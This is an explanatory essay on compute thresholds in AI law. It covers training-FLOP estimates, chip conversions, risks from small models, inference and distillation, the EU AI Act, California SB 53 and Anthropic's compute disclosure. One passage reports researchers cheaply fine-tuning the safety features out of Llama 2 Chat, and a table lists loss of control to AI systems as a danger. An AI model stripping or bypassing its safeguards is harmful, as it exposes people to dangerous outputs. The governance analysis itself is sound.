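# Compute thresholds in AI governance: where the line should sit and which dangers lie below it

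## Compute, thresholds and the meanings of small scale

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, or the hardware that supplies it. In the last few years legislators have begun to use it to decide which AI systems a law covers. They set a compute threshold, usually a number of arithmetic operations, and attach duties to any model whose training took more than that. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations and several US states have one of 10^26, while some treaty proposals would prohibit training above a set amount.

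A threshold of this kind exempts university groups, most small companies and people who use AI on a laptop, because they do not train models at that scale. It also rests on the assumption that the dangerous models are the ones trained with the most compute. Most of the disagreement over where the line should sit, or whether it should be based on compute at all, is about how far that assumption holds.

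### Why governments look to hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, plus people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, and taking a paper off a website doesn't remove the copies people have already made. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip is a physical object, so the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else, and whoever holds the chip can refuse access or disconnect it. Chips are also easy to count, and their specification sheets list their performance, whereas nobody has a good way to measure the skill of a research team. A large training run is hard to hide because it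 takes thousands of chips in a building that needs a lot of power and cooling.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90 per cent, on figures from 2021 to 2023. A government that wants to know where new AI chips go therefore needs the cooperation of a handful of firms. It can also leave other computing alone, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

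In practice governments know less than this suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, attributed another 1.1 million to China, and left about 3.4 million with a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing threshold regimes rely on figures that developers report about their own training runs, with no independent technical check.

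### Operations, speed, and where a line can attach

"Compute" can refer to two quantities that are easy to confuse. FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or group of chips performs them, measured per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the count to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an A100 chip, which Nvidia rates at 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds).

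Under President Biden, the United States set thresholds of both kinds. Export controls applied to the most advanced data-centre chips. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and on any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough links between its chips and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

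These lines cover different things. A chip control applies at the sale, before anyone knows what the buyer will do. A cluster line applies to anyone who possesses enough hardware, whether it trains new models or only runs finished ones. A training line applies only to training runs, so the owner of an enormous cluster who trains only small models has no obligations under it. A developer can also cross the training line without coming near the cluster line. A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second, working at 40 per cent of that speed, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and one a tenth of the size would take about 290 days.

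### Estimating the total for a model

For language models there is a simple estimate of training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls it the standard approximation, and its estimates are close to developers' own figures where those have been published.

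Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is the total Meta itself gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs one more step. It has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pre-training (the long main run on general text) used 14.8 trillion tokens. The convention is to count only the active parameters:

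6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times the figure for active parameters alone, and would move the model from well below the European threshold to well above it. The smaller figure is correct because idle parameters do no arithmetic, but the case shows how much a design choice can reduce training compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other open models of its day, and its pre-training took less than a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

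Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for which activities count towards the total. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also counts work done before release to improve the model, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of data). Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out. They wrote in 2024 that it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream developers also fine-tune the same base model many times, so keeping a running total would be impractical.

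Those points about measurement are reasonable, but the same paper cites estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have as much effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Such improvements can take little compute. DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, under 0.2 per cent of the total it reports, and in that stage transferred reasoning skills from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1. An official who looked only at the operation count would hardly notice this step.

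### From operations to chips

A total such as 10^25 operations is easier to understand when converted into machines. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a rated peak of about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format common in training. No training run reaches this peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The fraction a run achieves is called its utilisation. Meta measured 400 trillion operations per second per chip when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, a utilisation of 41 per cent.

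A reasonable estimate for one H100 is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Dividing a training total by that number gives the number of chips needed to finish in a hundred days.

| Training total | H100s running for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | about 11,000 |
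| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | about 950 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 |
| 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (Llama 3.2 3B) | about 47 |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 29 |

DeepSeek reports pre-training its model on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, for 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by those chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, close to Meta's figure.

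These chip counts are rough. At 30 per cent utilisation, which Sastry and colleagues assumed when they priced a run of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, the same run would need about 39,000 chips. Faster chips would lower that number. Longer runs also need fewer chips, so a total of 10^24 operations can mean 290 chips for 100 days or 29 chips for almost three years.

The conversion still gives some sense of what an outside observer could notice. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Over 100 days, a 10^26 run needs about three times that many chips, while a 10^25 run needs fewer than a third and could already be done in a data centre that satellites might miss. A 10^23 run needs four servers of eight chips each. The argument that compute is easy to detect is therefore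 strong for the largest runs in the table but becomes weak well before the smallest.

### Three kinds of small-scale use

Sastry and colleagues therefore concluded that compute rules should apply only to industrial-scale compute, meaning large data centres, the advanced chips in them and the training runs that need them. They acknowledged that approaches beyond compute governance are likely necessary for "small-scale uses of compute that could pose major risks", and gave specialised AI for military use as an example. This point takes up one sentence of their introduction, with a footnote that mentions direct measurement of a system's capabilities as one emerging approach. It leaves open how much danger lies below an industrial-scale line, and what besides compute could control it.

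"Small-scale" can refer to at least three situations: training a specialised model cheaply, running a model derived from a large one on modest hardware, or sending a few queries to a large model that a company hosts. One project can combine them, for instance by using a hosted model to write the training data for a small one. The distinction still matters because a regulator learns quite different things from a training threshold in each situation.

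Small scale can also mean a specialised model trained with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance at that task with fewer than 10^23 operations, about two orders of magnitude less than GPT-4. By the conversion above, that is under 30 H100s running for 100 days. The military example from Sastry and colleagues is another case. When all of a model's training falls below the threshold, the developer has nothing to report, and the regulator does not learn that the model exists.

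Lowering the threshold enough to reach such models would also catch ordinary language models, because an operation count does not indicate a model's subject matter. The *UberWeb* table of small open models puts Llama 3.2 3B at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and Qwen3-4B at 8.6 × 10^23, and both are general-purpose language models. A general threshold at 10^23 would catch both and still miss AlphaFold 2. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that compute rules aimed at dangerous models of this size could be ineffective or could burden harmless work.

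A separate, lower threshold for one type of training data does better on this point. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists among the known weaknesses of compute thresholds that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and a separate threshold accounts for this. But officials have to know in advance which kinds of data are dangerous, and they depend on developers to come forward, because nothing about a few dozen chips would prompt anyone to ask.

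**A derived model on modest hardware** builds on expensive training that somebody else has already paid for. If the original model was above the threshold, the regulator was told about it once and had a chance to insist on tests before the developer decided whether to publish the weights (the trained parameters). Once the weights are published or stolen, copying them is free, and the threshold gives the regulator no further information about who holds the model or what they have done to it.

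Altering a copy of a model can be very cheap. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers used $200 and a single GPU to fine-tune the safety features out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which it complied with the vast majority of requests for harmful information. Running a copy takes more hardware, though still little by industrial standards. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eleven H100s. An 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle.

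Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes the compute count misleading. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. By the standard formula, pre-training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of what the larger model needed. Part of the small model's quality comes from the large one, but its compute total does not reflect this. Recital 111 of the AI Act would add the compute spent on generating synthetic data, but it does not mention the compute spent on training the model that generated the data.

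The original model may itself have been below the threshold. DeepSeek published the weights of V3, which was trained with a third of the compute at which the European presumption begins.

A user who sends a few queries to a large hosted model needs no special hardware. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since the parameters don't have to be adjusted afterwards. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so a thousand-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP, some 44 billion times less than the pre-training. The provider, however, does need special hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek serves its large models on H800s, in units of 32 chips to process prompts and 144 chips to write replies. Each chip in the larger unit produces about 1,850 tokens per second, so the thousand-token answer takes up roughly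 half a second of one chip's time.

No compute threshold could detect a use that small. Yet this is the easiest of the three situations to supervise by other means, because a company holds the model, has an account for each customer and can refuse a request. A training threshold helps indirectly, by identifying which developers should have safeguards, but it gives no information about the query. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and found that all three attach duties to training compute but none to inference, the running of a trained model.

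Inference can also use a lot of compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that answering all of a popular model's users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it did. A single user can also use a lot by having a model reason at length or attempt a problem many times. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. He offers these numbers as an illustration, not as measurements. If they are roughly right, a model that no current law would flag by its training compute could perform like one above the highest threshold for anyone willing to pay for the extra inference.

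## The case for governing only industrial-scale compute

Some researchers hold that governments should regulate only industrial-scale compute. They think that compute rules are a poor way to reach small models, that trying would cause harm of its own, and that close oversight of the largest developers gives everyone else time to prepare. They don't claim that small models are harmless. Lennart Heim, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, wrote or co-wrote five of the papers behind this case, so agreement among those papers should count for less than agreement among five independent groups.

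### The guardrails and the harms behind them

Sastry and colleagues consider some intrusive ways to regulate compute, such as an international register of AI chips and chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and describe the damage such powers could do. Almost everything people do now involves a computer at some point, so records of someone's computing can expose their health, politics or private life. Companies' computing records contain trade secrets, and would be a better target for thieves if a regulator gathered them in one place.

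Sastry and colleagues also have a broader worry about power, because a state that can decide who gets to compute controls something the economy and political life depend on. They point out that centralised power has in the past entrenched inequality, silenced dissent and led to bad economic decisions, and that large companies may try to turn the rules to their own advantage. They also think digital technology has produced so much growth largely because people can write and run most software without asking permission.

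Most of these harms get worse as the rules reach more people, and the first of the paper's five guardrails is accordingly a limit on scope:

1. Exclude small-scale AI compute, and all computing that has nothing to do with AI.
2. Collect as little private information as possible, and use technology that reveals less of it.
3. Use compute controls only for harms that governments have to prevent in advance.
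4. Review the controlled technologies and the thresholds at least once a year.
5. Write safeguards into law, such as limits on what a regulator may demand, protection for whistleblowers and a right to go to court.

The exclusion is practical because AI hardware is easy to distinguish from other hardware. The authors estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of even the most advanced chips produced in 2022. They also argued in 2024 that no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

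Executive Order 14110, since revoked, showed that a rule at this scale need not be very intrusive. It directed the Department of Commerce to draft rules requiring cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers who bought enough capacity for a training run of that size. A cloud company could identify those customers from records it already keeps, such as hours of chip time, chip type and how the chips are linked, without singling out a student who rented one GPU.

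Under the third guardrail, Sastry and colleagues would keep compute controls for catastrophes and threats to national security. Their reason is that law usually deals with harm afterwards, through fines and damages, and this works badly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

They admit that the boundary between consumer and industrial hardware may not last. A group could in principle link many gaming GPUs together to train a model, and a determined one might accept the loss of performance. If that happens, they would have governments turn to tools other than compute, and they don't suggest extending the rules to gaming cards.

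### What a regulator gains by counting operations

Pistillo and colleagues list six properties that make training compute a good basis for law, and Heim and Koessler give almost the same list. The most important is that compute tracks a model's ability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, falls fairly smoothly with more training compute, given enough data and parameters to match. These regular relationships are called scaling laws.

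Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this unevenness supports a threshold, because nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a new model might be able to do, but a regulator can at least examine the models most likely to have unexpected abilities.

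Developers also can't easily do without compute. A developer who uses less of it to stay below the threshold, without improving its methods, gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator would have wanted. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can make a model do badly on one test without making it much less capable. Developers can still evade a compute threshold in some ways, and Pistillo and colleagues mention creative accounting, outsourcing and moving to a country with looser rules.

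Compute also has three advantages as a measure. A count of operations is a single number that means the same thing on different machines. Developers can estimate it before training starts, since they have to budget for the run, so a law can require good security before there are any weights to steal, whereas a test of the model's abilities has to wait until the model exists. A cloud provider can also check the number without seeing the customer's code or data, because it already bills by the chip-hour. This last advantage is mostly unrealized so far, since regulators still rely on developers' own reports.

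The sixth property is that using more compute takes more money. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024 and of a 10^25 run at about $7 million. Their figures are optimistic, because at their rental price of $1.80 per H100 per hour and the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the 10^26 run would cost about $125 million. On either estimate, a company that can pay for the hardware can also afford some safety tests.

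But compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to prevent this by covering a newly trained model only if the training compute had also cost more than $100 million.

Most of the properties on this list make compute convenient to administer. A number can be objective and easy to calculate and check without having much to do with danger. The case for using compute to find dangerous models depends on the first property, its connection to danger, which Heim and Koessler acknowledge is loose.

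### A filter that starts the inquiry

Training compute has been called "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and more capable models often pose more risk. Each step is uncertain, especially the last, because risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well prepared society is.

Their answer is to limit the duties that crossing the line triggers. A measure that is easy to apply but rough should bring only cheap and provisional duties. Expensive or permanent ones should depend on something closer to the actual risk, even if that takes more work to establish. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess the dangers. It might also have to take a few precautions, such as securing the weights, which it could drop if the tests turned out well.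 The results would determine any further duties.

Other regulation works this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. The number of users is a sensible way to choose which platforms to examine, though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level before it begins a full ecological assessment.

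This is a good answer to the complaint that many large models are harmless. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some tests and paperwork, and the second stage corrects the mistake. It is a weaker answer for small models, because a dangerous model below the line never reaches the second stage. The EU's AI Act partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, but the Commission first has to know about the model.

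Heim and Koessler would also keep most AI law independent of compute. They would apply rules against hiring discrimination according to how a model is used, copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size, and criminal and liability law to everyone. Someone who commits fraud with a model on a laptop is still guilty of fraud. These laws cover many everyday harms, but mostly after they have happened, and they do little to prevent the catastrophes that were the reason to act in advance.

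### Why the largest developers should meet the danger first

Leaving models below the compute threshold ungoverned would be much easier to accept if dangerous abilities appeared in large models well before they appeared in small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they expect this.

They start from the falling price of a given result. Training a model to label pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. There are two reasons for such a fall. As chips improve, a dollar buys more operations, and as methods improve, each operation achieves more. If i is the money a developer spends on compute, b is the number of operations it buys and p is the performance of the model, then

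b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. As both improve, the same i gives a higher p.

This lowers the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that any fixed sum can buy, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone else, so they can keep moving ahead while others reach the levels those developers have already passed.

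Suppose that a dangerous ability, X, appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. A large company spends heavily to stay at the frontier, a smaller firm has a moderate budget, and an individual has very little money. At first none of them can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large company gets there first because it started closest. With further improvement the smaller firm can do it too, but by then the large company may have reached a still more dangerous ability, Y. Eventually the individual can afford to train a model with X.

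Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". During this period, a government that oversees only the largest developers can require them to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results, which gives it time to prepare before those capabilities spread. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that compute rules may influence when a capability becomes available to others, but not whether it does.

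The length of this period decides how much the argument is worth. Pilz and colleagues draw their curves only as illustrations, but a simple assumption gives a rough idea. If efficiency multiplies the value of every budget by the same factor each year, then

delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly factor)

They cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI hardware doubles every two years, and that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these trends multiply what a dollar can achieve by about 3.6 each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be 1.8 years behind, and one with a hundredth would be 3.6 years behind. An individual with $1,000 would be about nine years behind a company that spends $100 million.

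One of their examples roughly agrees with this. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Still, image recognition is a weak guide to other kinds of model, and the answer is sensitive to how fast costs fall. If they fell tenfold each year, the individual would need five years instead of nine.

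The simple model also holds spending constant, but the leaders have increased theirs much faster than anyone else, which lengthens the delay. Pilz and colleagues report a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest. Leading developers have also become more secretive about their methods, which lengthens the delay further by making those methods harder to copy.

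The delay before followers catch up can be shorter than this. Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so nobody can gain much of a lead there. The calculation also assumes that followers have to train their own models. If the leader publishes its weights, or someone steals them, the delay for that model drops to almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues therefore ask developers to be cautious about publishing the weights of advanced models and to give them only to responsible researchers. Without some such restraint, the largest developers could discover a danger first and still leave nobody time to prepare.

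### Preparing for what small users will have

Supporters of this view make two main proposals for the critical period. One is to build defences with the leading models. Sastry and colleagues expect many risky abilities to become possible on hardware that no compute rule covers, and they want society to use the larger, governable machines to prepare for that. In computer security, for example, a company with a more advanced model could find and repair a flaw before an attacker with a weaker model could exploit it. Even if the two models were equally good, the company could run many more copies than the attacker.

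Pilz and colleagues don't expect this to happen by itself. Large developers may see no profit in defensive work, so governments may have to pay for it or set up joint projects. The advantage is also greatest against individuals, because a hostile state or a careless large company could train a model much closer to the frontier.

The other proposal is to change society so that a widely available AI capability does less damage. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions, and cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

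Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Compute rules and safeguards inside a model act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the last three, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

A criminal might use a language model to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff in order to steal designs. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by making employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff to recognise such emails and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gets less of value. None of these measures depends on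 which model the criminal used or how much compute went into it.

They apply the same scheme to three larger dangers:

| Danger | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminal penalties; proof that an account holder is human | Records of where a picture came from; tools that detect AI content | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new vote |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | International agreements to prosecute; better detection of intruders | AI that finds and repairs flaws; shared warnings | Backup power; repair drills; compensation |
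| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automation in high-stakes roles | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removal of harmful systems from their roles; shared incident reports |

Managing AI risks well takes a repeated cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice and measuring the result. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to sustain this cycle "resilience". Oversight of large training runs helps with the first step, because reports of compute use can show in advance where new abilities are most likely to appear.

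Adaptation also appeals to anyone who wants to leave small users alone, because a society that can withstand the misuse of a model has less need to restrict it. Removing knowledge of virology from a model, for example, might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who work on disease. How far adaptation can reduce the need for such restrictions is unknown. The measures in the table are illustrations, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about their merits.

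### When the warning or the defence fails

The argument from timing doesn't apply to dangers that arise without a large general model, as Heim and Pilz concede in a footnote to *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Their example is a specialised model that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with its host. Such a model could help someone develop a biological weapon without needing much compute to train.

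Pilz and colleagues put the training of an early version of DeepMind's AlphaFold at only 10^20 FLOP. One H100 running at a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second could do that in about three days. A university group could be the first to build a model of this size, so no large developer would have built one earlier and been able to warn others. Pilz and colleagues think that most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in large general models. That is reasonable for general skills such as hacking, but they don't count dangerous abilities to support it, and it gives no protection against the exceptions.

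Even where a large developer does reach an ability first, it has to notice the ability, tell the government, and keep the weights from spreading while others prepare. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may miss some abilities until a model is already in wide use. The people who receive the warning then have to act on it. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades to put in place after its harms were widely understood, and they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. On the rough calculation above, a moderately funded follower might be two to four years behind. That may be long enough to repair software, but it is very short for passing a new law or setting up a new public institution.

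Defence can also bring back the harms that the exemption for small users was meant to prevent. According to Pilz and colleagues, a system that protects people from manipulation by AI might have to monitor their private messages, and one that protects a computer network might need permission to act on it without human approval. A government could leave people's laptops unregulated but still read more of what they write. Pilz and colleagues recognise the problem and call for privacy standards, but they don't show that an effective defence could always meet them.

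The most serious difficulty is that in some fields a better model may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues' main example is biotechnology, where a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They conclude that the spread of models in such a field "may pose an unacceptable risk", even if the leaders are still improving. They add that both compute oversight and defence may be inadequate if AI enables individuals to cause significant harm.

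For such cases, they recommend that governments prepare stronger measures early, including moratoria on particular areas of research. Heim and Pilz also mention tighter control over access to compute, to delay the spread of a capability that favours attackers. That could work for a capability that still takes a large training run, but for a biological model that trains on a single chip, the controls would have to cover hardware that the first guardrail exempts. Pilz and colleagues make the more practical suggestion of controlling what an attacker still needs after using the model, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

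## The case for a lower legal threshold

Even if compute rules should cover only industrial-scale training, the American threshold may be too high. Three US states set theirs at 10^26 operations, while the European Union's main threshold is 10^25. A run at the EU threshold is still industrial, since by the earlier conversion it takes about 2,900 H100s for a hundred days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued since June 2026 that US law should use the lower figure too.

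| Rule | Training compute | Meaning of the line | Does revenue also count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk | No |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Defines a frontier model | Yes, above $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Defines a frontier model | Yes |
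| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Defines a frontier model | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Developers had to report to the federal government | No |

The lower of the two European figures helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings duties mainly about documentation and copyright. Even small language models such as Llama 3.2 3B are above it. Duties to assess and reduce large-scale dangers begin at the higher figure, 10^25.

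The New York and Illinois laws are similar to California's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California's law came first, and its history explains how the American compute threshold was set.

### How California came to leave smaller models out

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in its last weeks, traces the law to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Like SB 53, SB 1047 used the 10^26 line, along with the $100 million cost test. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models that could change the law's scope by regulation, so the number would not have been permanent. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a new approach, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, wrote the much narrower SB 53 to carry out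 their recommendations.

Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an amendment that added a $100 million annual revenue test to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September 2025, legislators had raised that figure to $500 million and excluded general-purpose models below the compute threshold. They had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee presents all of these changes as responses to the bill's opponents.

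Another of the September changes made the threshold harder to correct. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. In the final version, the California Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, which must pass another law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and then every year. Requiring a new law for each update falls short of the advice of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, which had said that any threshold will inevitably go out of date and that legislators should therefore make the definitions quick and easy to update.

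SB 53 still addresses smaller models in two places. It encourages developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models below the threshold, but doesn't require them to. It also contains a finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. So the Legislature treated the exclusion of these models as provisional.

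The law as passed has two levels of duty. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model that includes the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow the plan, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model.

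These duties depend on the model as well as the company. A large developer with one model above 10^26 operations must have a plan, but the plan only has to cover its frontier models. If its next model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for that model or reports of incidents involving it. This matters because the best models are not always above the line.

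### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some were well below the line. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported his statement the next day in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. AI companies usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure had a drawback, but thought the matter had become too important for secrecy.

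Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure on the same day, as ITHome reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Because both executives work for Anthropic, his statement doesn't independently confirm the figure, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and didn't explain how he had counted. The method could change the answer, because developers have no agreed standard for what to count. After pre-training, companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training process rewards it for success. Counting only pre-training could put a model under 10^26, and including reinforcement learning could put it over. The claim would be much more useful to legislators if it came with a table of models and a statement of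 what each figure includes.

Still, it is plausible that a leading model could use this little compute. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use pre-training loss, a model's prediction error, as a common speed limit for the industry. Kaplan compared it with models' scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses internally:

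| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss in the table but the second-worst score. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

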